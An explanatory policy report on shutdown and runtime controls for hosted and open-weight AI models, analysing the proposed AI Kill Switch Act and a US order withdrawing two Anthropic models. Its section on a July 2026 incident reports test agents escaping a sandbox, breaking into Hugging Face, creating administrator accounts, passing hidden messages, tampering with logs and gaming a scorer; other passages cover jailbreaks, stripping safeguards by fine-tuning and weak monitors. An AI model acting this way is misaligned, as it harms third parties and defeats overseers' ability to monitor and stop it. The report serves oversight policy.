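# Runtime Rules and Pre-Release Controls for Hosted AI Services and Open-Weight Models

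## Hosted services and released weights: who can still act after launch

A company can offer an AI model as a hosted service, running it on computers the company controls and letting people use it through an app or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing it as a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can download and run.

Whether a model is hosted or released as downloadable weights determines who can act when something goes wrong. The company behind a hosted service can slow it, bar a user or switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). No developer can do this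 to every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. Downloadable models are only six months to a year behind the best closed models, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats.

### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model uses a very long calculation to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, explains in its 2024 report on open models that numbers called weights determine the output, and that training sets their values by running the model through many examples. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

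gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives a sense of scale. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters and comes as a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Running it takes one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Inference is the name for this running of a trained model to produce outputs, and because it costs so much less than training, a published file is useful to people who could never have made it.

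Some open models need expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100s, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Large models therefore tend to run in commercial data centres, as the NTIA observed, and rules can apply to the owners of those centres.

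Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and it takes a small fraction of the original effort. A single server of H100s is enough for the larger gpt-oss model, and consumer hardware for the smaller one, according to the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*. (Hugging Face is a website where developers share models.)

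Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. They place others around the model, such as a filter that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The host of a service can keep both kinds in place. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, a step that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

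Hosted models are also vulnerable. Users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning interface. But the developer of a hosted model has a chance to notice the attack and close the account.

### The range of access

Access to a model can range from internal use only to weights that anyone can copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) describes most of the options, with examples. The most closed is to keep the model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. A developer can also give access to selected partners, such as outside testers. A hosted app, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, is open to the public, but only through the interface the developer designed. An application programming interface (API), which Anthropic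 offered for Claude 4, lets customers' own software send requests to the model, so other companies can build it into their products.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune models through the interface. The customer sends examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered weights on its own computers. The developer can later withdraw this access, as OpenAI is doing. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, since May 2026 it has refused self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

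The next arrangements release the weights themselves. In a gated download, people must request access to the file, and Hugging Face lets the publisher of any model turn on this requirement. Some gates are light. For the family of open models described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the site records each downloader's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter gate for the most capable models, a verified-access programme that would release the file only to credentialed researchers. A public download, as for DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss-120b, has no gate.

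These steps are uneven. Up to and including fine-tuning through an interface, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so it can later withdraw the access it grants, but it loses that ability from the gated download onwards. A gate controls who gets the file from the publisher but not what that person does with it, which may include passing it on. The French company Mistral AI deliberately demonstrated this when it released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system built so that no single party controls it. Licence terms come with the file but are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in military applications which their licence expressly prohibited.

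### Who holds each lever

Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: monitor and rate-limit usage, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They write that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Some of the controls pass to other companies, however, because many people who use an open-weight model buy access from a company that has downloaded it. OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* lists several companies that host the same weights, and OpenRouter sends each request to one of them according to price and speed. Each host is in roughly the same position towards its own customers as OpenAI is towards ChatGPT users.

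| Lever | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts published weights | A user runs a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See usage | Developer | Host, for its own customers | User alone |
| Limit the rate of use | Developer | Host, for its own customers | User alone, up to what the hardware allows |
| Bar a user | Developer | Host, but the user can go to another host or download the file | Nobody |
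| Update safeguards | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, if it chooses to | User, if they choose to |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer | Host, for its own service | User, if they choose to |
| Shut down | Developer | Host, for its own service; other copies keep running | User |

People tend to forget the middle column, and its controls are weaker than they look because each host chooses its own. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss model card that companies using the models will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's products. One host may therefore run a strict filter while a competitor runs none.

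The right-hand column also needs a qualification. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on one's own hardware, from self-hosting more broadly, which includes renting machines from a cloud company. A cloud company can end the rental, which stops that copy of the model from running, even if the company doesn't know which model it was.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the moment of inference, using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production, but the rating measures only whether the technology exists. When Ansari assessed the mechanisms against different opponents, the results were favourable only where the host cooperated and the user had low to medium skill. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the ratings do not cover private copies.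 The findings are more encouraging for altered models on commercial hosts. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls that the platform keeps outside it can survive, such as requiring the customer who uploads the model to log in.

OpenAI's planned retirement of two versions of GPT-4o is an example of the shutdown row. Both will be retired from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, and every version that customers fine-tuned from them will stop on the same schedule. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It uses "shutdown" to mean that a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface, though some customers may still arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. A shutdown rule would therefore need to specify whether a model still running on dedicated capacity counts as shut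 down.

### The GPT-4o rollback and gpt-oss-120b

GPT-4o also provides the clearest case of a host using several controls in quick succession. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, the company reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host puts before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

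The pre-release checks had missed the fault, and the runtime controls made up for that failure. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and went ahead.

On 5 August 2025 the same company published gpt-oss-120b. Its Hugging Face page has shown 3,626,226 downloads for a single month, though one firm may download the file many times. If OpenAI had then found the same fault in this model, it could have taken down its download page, published a corrected file and asked the commercial hosts to switch. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads slows the spread of a model, and a safer replacement helps make the old version obsolete.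 But neither step changes or removes the copies people have already downloaded. On the day of release, OpenAI wrote in the model card that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access if attackers used the model to cause harm.

Casper and colleagues use this pair of cases to show how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The cases also show an advantage of publishing. The bad update reached ChatGPT's users within two days because one company controlled the model they all relied on, and it had not announced the change in advance. Someone with a private copy keeps the same version until they decide to replace it, which Solaiman and colleagues count among the benefits of local hosting, along with privacy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified systems cut off from outside networks, without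 any relationship to OpenAI. Released weights appeal to such a user because no outsider can change the model or shut it off.

Sycophancy was also an easy fault to catch, because it showed up in ordinary conversations within days. A rollback would have done less about harm that a few users caused quietly, or harm that was complete before the rollback began.

### When a control acts, and what it acts on

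A control can act before or after release, and it can act on a hosted service or on a file of model weights. Arguments about open and closed models often confuse these two distinctions by treating runtime control as the method for closed models and pre-release control as the method for open ones. All four combinations are possible, but very few controls can act on a weights file after its release.

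Hosted services can be checked before launch. OpenAI reviewed its GPT-4o update this way, though the review was unsuccessful. Governments can also take part. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily let officials test the cyber capabilities of advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such a test makes sense for any advanced model, but checks before release matter more when the company plans to publish the weights. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to find out what an attacker could get from it.

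Whoever hosts an open-weight model as a service can still control that service after the weights are released. In October 2025 Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a tool for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented defamatory news stories about her. VentureBeat reported that Gemma stayed available through Google's API. Copies of the weights on other people's computers also kept working.

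Developers have very little control over the weights file itself after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the difficulty as the lack of a central point from which a developer could observe how people use downloaded weights. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a modified model to its source, but these are harder to maintain in open weights than behind an interface, and tracing a model does not stop anyone from using it.

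The distinction matters for how laws are worded. With ChatGPT, OpenAI could obey a law requiring "the developer" to be able to shut down "the model", but it could not do so with gpt-oss-120b because others hold copies of the weights. A law requiring whoever operates a service to be able to stop it would cover OpenAI and every commercial host of gpt-oss, but not private copies.

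## Writing a shutdown duty for a hosted service

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill is fifteen pages long, and much of its practical effect depends on the definitions at the end.

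### Who would owe the duty

The bill concerns AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates this technology, or a system containing it, and offers the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together, the company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

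These thresholds leave out most of the industry. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so it would cross the $100 million threshold only if an H100 chip rented for about $48 an hour, and H100s rent for a few dollars. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she also points out that the bill goes further than earlier state bills because it includes companies that build a powerful model into their own systems. Such a company can cut off its own customers, but it can't stop the inference unless it also runs the underlying model.

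The table applies the definitions to three firms, assuming that each model cost more than $100 million to develop.

| Firm | Operates the model for others? | Earns $500 million a year from it? | Owes the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Yes | Yes, if the service is large enough | Yes |
| Developer that only publishes weights | No, users download a file | Unlikely, if the file is free | No |
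| Cloud company that hosts someone else's published weights | Yes | Yes, in this example | Yes |

The bill's definitions depend on who operates a model and sells access to it, regardless of who trained it. A cloud company with enough revenue from hosting one expensive open model would therefore owe the same duty as OpenAI. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He reasoned that people can download such a model and change whatever they want, so there is little point in working with the company to fix it. He is right about private copies and firms that only publish weights. But a host could comply because it controls its own servers, though other hosts would keep running the model.

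The wording is less clear for a developer that both publishes a model and sells access to it. The bill would require the developer to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the rules would need to specify whether this covers only the developer's own service or every copy of the model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write those rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. CISA would also have to update the definitions of who and what the bill covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the $500 million and $100 million thresholds are only starting values. CISA must consider, among other factors, how a model's weights are made available, and it could use that factor to cover publishers of weights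 or to exclude them explicitly. If covered, publishers still couldn't stop downloaded copies, but they could report incidents, and Lieu did not rule out making open-weight models "part of the alert system" later.

CISA should also fix the revenue test. It counts money earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the bill defines the technology as a single AI system. Read literally, the bill would not cover a model launched in 2026 until 2027 at the earliest, because the model had no revenue in 2025. By 2027, the company may have replaced it. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend to exempt the newest models. Counting a company's revenue from all its covered models would solve this.

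### How California's SB 1047 treated copies

California's legislature faced the problem of published copies two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from training a very large model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown." The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. An early draft defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives, and developers of open models feared that it would stop them from publishing weights at all. The narrower version that the legislature passed in August 2024 covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer.

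SB 1047 dealt with some of those other copies by giving duties to other companies. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the result and took on the shutdown duty for it. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to be able to shut down a customer's machines if the customer rented enough of them to train a covered model.

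Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected less to the shutdown clause than to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this focus could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same $100 million threshold and is open to the same criticism. It lacks SB 1047's reference to control, which a drafter could easily add. A company can meet a duty to stop every copy that it operates or controls, including those on rented machines.

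### What a company would have to be able to do

The bill requires a company to be able to do four things: stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the technology down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. Suspension applies when the company or the Secretary has identified a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service.

The bill then describes a graduated set of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow the model's output, limit access or computing power, or disable one capability, such as an agent's web browser, while the chatbot stays up. It could also suspend the model, shut it down, or move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The measure should match the severity and immediacy of the risk. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the ability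 to throttle a model as a requirement for developers, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider imposing it.

There is no definition of "shut down", or of how it differs from stopping inference. On a sensible reading, ending user access would still let the company's own staff run the model, stopping inference would halt its output for everyone, and shutting it down would also end any training. There is also no limit on how long each measure may take. A company that needs a week to stop its model does, in a sense, have the ability to stop it, so the rules should set a time limit, in minutes or hours, for each measure.

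The deadlines are also in an odd order. CISA's binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but its voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown are due after 180. Companies might have to build the ability to shut down a service before they see the standards.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may call for any of the four abilities. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. It must also report its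 reasons to Congress, but has no deadline for doing so.

The department could issue subpoenas in its investigations, a power that individual members of Congress lack. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered two representatives' questions about the Hugging Face break-in but did not hand over the logs. The public might still learn little, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information requests the non-public information that companies submit.

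The company has little time to challenge an order, and must obey it while the Secretary reconsiders. Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to petition the Secretary to reconsider. If it petitions at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order, and must file by 30 April, 60 days after the order was issued. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so a well-prepared company would go to court on the first day. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, and it does not specify what a company must show to have the order lifted.

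The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, so ten days would cost up to $200 million. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day, so a company that went ten days without a working shutdown ability would owe up to $20 million. The department can impose either fine only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and it must consider factors such as good faith and earlier violations.

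Whether these fines would deter a company depends on its size. A firm at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the smaller fine exceeds its daily revenue from it. A firm earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more each day than the $20 million maximum, and could in principle treat the fine as a cost of staying online. Against such a firm, the department would do better to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to intervene.

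The penalties also have a gap. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, and it could reduce the $20 million in the example to nothing. But the exemption applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company that failed to stop a dangerous model because its shutdown system broke could argue that it had a month to repair the system. Limiting the exemption to the duty to maintain the abilities would close the gap.

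### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

The sponsors presented their bill partly as a response to the break-in, so the break-in is a fair test of the bill's triggers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, escaped the isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the answers to the tasks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The other, a research prototype that the company never meant to release, did most of the damage.

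The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

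Only the second requires actual harm. An order that has to wait for an incident therefore doesn't always have to wait for a disaster.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents resisted a shutdown instruction or caused harm on the scale of the second trigger. There is more evidence of concealment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk. They found that the agents worked together for days to make the test's scorer accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The scorer is arguably not a "monitoring mechanism", but the logs may well be part of one.

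Loss of control fits better, although its definition concerns unintended goals. OpenAI's first statement described models that were "hyperfocused" on their assigned goal of solving the test, so only their methods were unintended. But the definition's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation and subverting a monitoring mechanism, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox comes close to both. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

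The exclusion for testing is a much bigger obstacle. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and used an unreleased model. The department could reply that the bill limits red-teaming to a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit, and that its agents were still working on the test when they broke in. OpenAI's argument is stronger under the current text.

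In May, agents in some of OpenAI's training runs had already found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet without permission. These earlier events were milder, but they might have counted more easily because training is not obviously testing.

The prototype was unavailable to customers and earned nothing, so on a strict reading OpenAI owed no duty for it, even if OpenAI's commercial models made it a covered company. Europe may have the same gap. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it is unsettled whether this applies to a model that was never on the market. SB 1047 would have handled this better, because its shutdown duty began before training and did not depend on a sale.

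To cover the next break-in, a drafter could limit the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment. Researchers could still provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox without triggering a government order, but a test that affected someone else's computers would fall under the duty. The duty should also apply to any sufficiently large model that a covered company runs, whether or not it is for sale.

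Even then, an order would have come too late for Hugging Face. The intrusion ended on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a new alert, and first connected the intrusion to its own agents the next day. The bill gives a company 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, so OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August. The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, although Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. If Congress wants what Carson described, it could add a power to act on imminent risk and limit any order made under that power to a few days unless a court extends it.

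### What a working shutdown needs

A large model runs on many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. To stop a model, a company has to know where all its copies are. OpenAI had trouble with this after the break-in, even with outside experts and every reason to look carefully. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July they found another one running. It was a little-used checkpoint (a saved version from some stage of training).

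An inventory should therefore list each version of the model, including fine-tuned ones and internal checkpoints, with the machines it runs on and a named person who can stop it. It also has to include versions running in other companies' clouds. An order under the bill binds the company that receives it, and a partner that runs the model under contract may need its own instruction. The contract should state who can give that instruction, at what hours, and how fast the partner must act. Bhargava says some customers already ask AI vendors for such clauses.

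Stopping the model is only part of shutting down an agent, because programs it started, accounts it created and credentials it used may remain active. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created, end six of their computing jobs and disable 311 software repositories they had used to pass messages. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account. According to Axios, it also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. Blocking credentials helps when the operator knows which ones an agent uses, but it would have done less about the agents in July, which found other people's credentials on the internet.

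Some users, such as a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages, need something to switch to when a service is shut down. This is why the bill includes backups and earlier versions among its measures and directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. The fallback has to be ready before the emergency. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and an older model still needs enough machines to run on. The older model may also have the same fault, so a hospital may be better served by a different company's model or by a staff member working from a list.

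Operators should preserve records before they start cleaning up, because the cleanup can destroy evidence. When the agents' activity knocked out a software server in early July, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and then rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the message board that the agents had been using, before the leaders handling the incident understood what the board was. Investigators could still examine the board later because OpenAI had saved the storage.

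The most important failure in this case came before any of these steps. On 27 June, OpenAI had a working switch but no rule requiring the people on call to use it. A monitoring tool alerted the company that day to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to the test and to the agents' improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server failure, the company fixed what it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) later complained to OpenAI that it had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack in real time.

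Under OpenAI's new default, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company improved the monitor knowing exactly what the agents had done, so the claim deserves some caution.

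Every shutdown plan depends on detection, because a company that can stop a model within a minute may still run it for weeks if no alarm goes off. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials, and Axios reports that the monitor caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them.

Drills would expose many of these problems. A useful drill stops a real service, perhaps in one region or on a model due for retirement, without warning the staff on duty. It measures the time from the instruction to the model's last answer. Afterwards, someone outside the company's network sends requests to every known address to check whether anything still replies. The shutdown has failed if a forgotten copy answers, a partner's cloud keeps serving customers, an agent's program keeps running, or the logs are missing. The bill requires no drills, and its audit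 comes only after an emergency order. An annual test, with the results sent to CISA, would be a modest addition.

### Objections to the power

The best-developed complaint concerns vagueness. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who pulls the trigger on an AI kill switch, what it shuts off and when this is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides. The Secretary does, acting through CISA's director and after consulting two other officials. The criticism is largely right about what gets shut off, given the missing definition of "shut down" and the uncertainty about copies. The bill lists the triggers for a shutdown, but some are very broad. For example, a chatbot that pursues an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context" could qualify, and the bill does not define that phrase.

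Others object to letting an official switch off a commercial service at all. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and criticism of that decision shows what can go wrong. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that there was no published threshold, technical finding, independent review or way to contest the decision. A letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) said that even justified interventions can do broader harm when their standards are opaque or ad hoc. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, described an enormous power with no coherent legal framework for its use.

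The bill is a real improvement because it supplies much of what was missing: written triggers, a report to Congress, a petition process and access to a court. It does not fully meet the objection, because whoever issues the order also hears the first appeal and can reject it by doing nothing. If a company petitions at the last moment, a mistaken order could keep its service offline for a week before anyone has to answer the petition. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that is nearly $10 million in lost revenue. The harm to customers who depend on the model would go beyond money, since some may be using it to defend computers against an attack. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and investigate the July break-in, and no order to an AI company could have shut those off partway through.

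The bill also requires a company to be able to suspend any user the Secretary has identified as a risk, and that risk can be a breach of the company's own terms of service. An order to suspend a user would still require a covered incident, but the government has no obvious need to enforce a private contract. Deleting the reference to terms of service would barely weaken the bill.

If an agent can take over the machines it runs on, a shutdown switch on those machines may not work, which is a reason to put the switch somewhere the agent cannot reach. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers, and it dismisses the bill as science fiction turned into policy. That scenario is harder to dismiss after July, when the agents gained administrator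 access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and to some of the credentials for its monitoring tools, though they did not lock anyone out. A better security objection is that a system that can stop a model everywhere is an attractive target for a hostile state or a criminal, and the more reliable the switch, the more damage a thief could do with it. The bill limits this risk by leaving the switch with the company and not requiring a remote control in government hands. A rule could also require two people to approve a full shutdown, as long as one of them is always on duty.

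Bhargava expects opposition because the functions are expensive and hard to add to existing systems. Lieu compares the bill to car crash testing and says it would not slow model development. The extra expense should be manageable, since the duty applies mainly to finished services and companies with this much revenue already run monitoring and on-call teams. The annual changes to the definitions are a more reasonable worry for smaller firms. CISA must consider the burden on small businesses when it revises the definitions, but the bill does not stop it from lowering the thresholds.

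### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported on 30 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, now numbered H.R. 9917. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, since House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him chair of their caucus.

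*Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, with federal standards that states could strengthen. He wants Congress to set broad principles and leave the details to agencies, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. In the Senate, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that senators did not expect it, or two other AI bills, to advance.

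## Ordering a running service withdrawn: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

About six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department used export controls because it had no law written for the purpose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

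### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

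At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came unexpectedly.

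The models stayed online, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off every user.

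After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

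On paper, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* describes what a hosted service usually knows about a user: an email address, a registration form and an internet address, which a cheap commercial service can disguise.

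Even perfect location records would not have identified everyone the order covered, because it included foreign people inside the United States unless they were lawful permanent residents. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Business customers made users harder to identify, because many reach the model through their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that an internal tool or automated agent could pass a foreign employee's request to the model without that person logging in to Claude.

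Lutnick may have wanted a complete shutdown. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a reporter's post about an exchange that Friday, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the company could not keep the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If he did want a complete shutdown, restricting access by nationality was simply the form that export law required. Nationality had little to do with the danger, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

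The partial restoration avoided the identity problem because nobody had to check passports one at a time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Listing organisations works for a hundred institutions, but it could not have restored a service with hundreds of millions of users.

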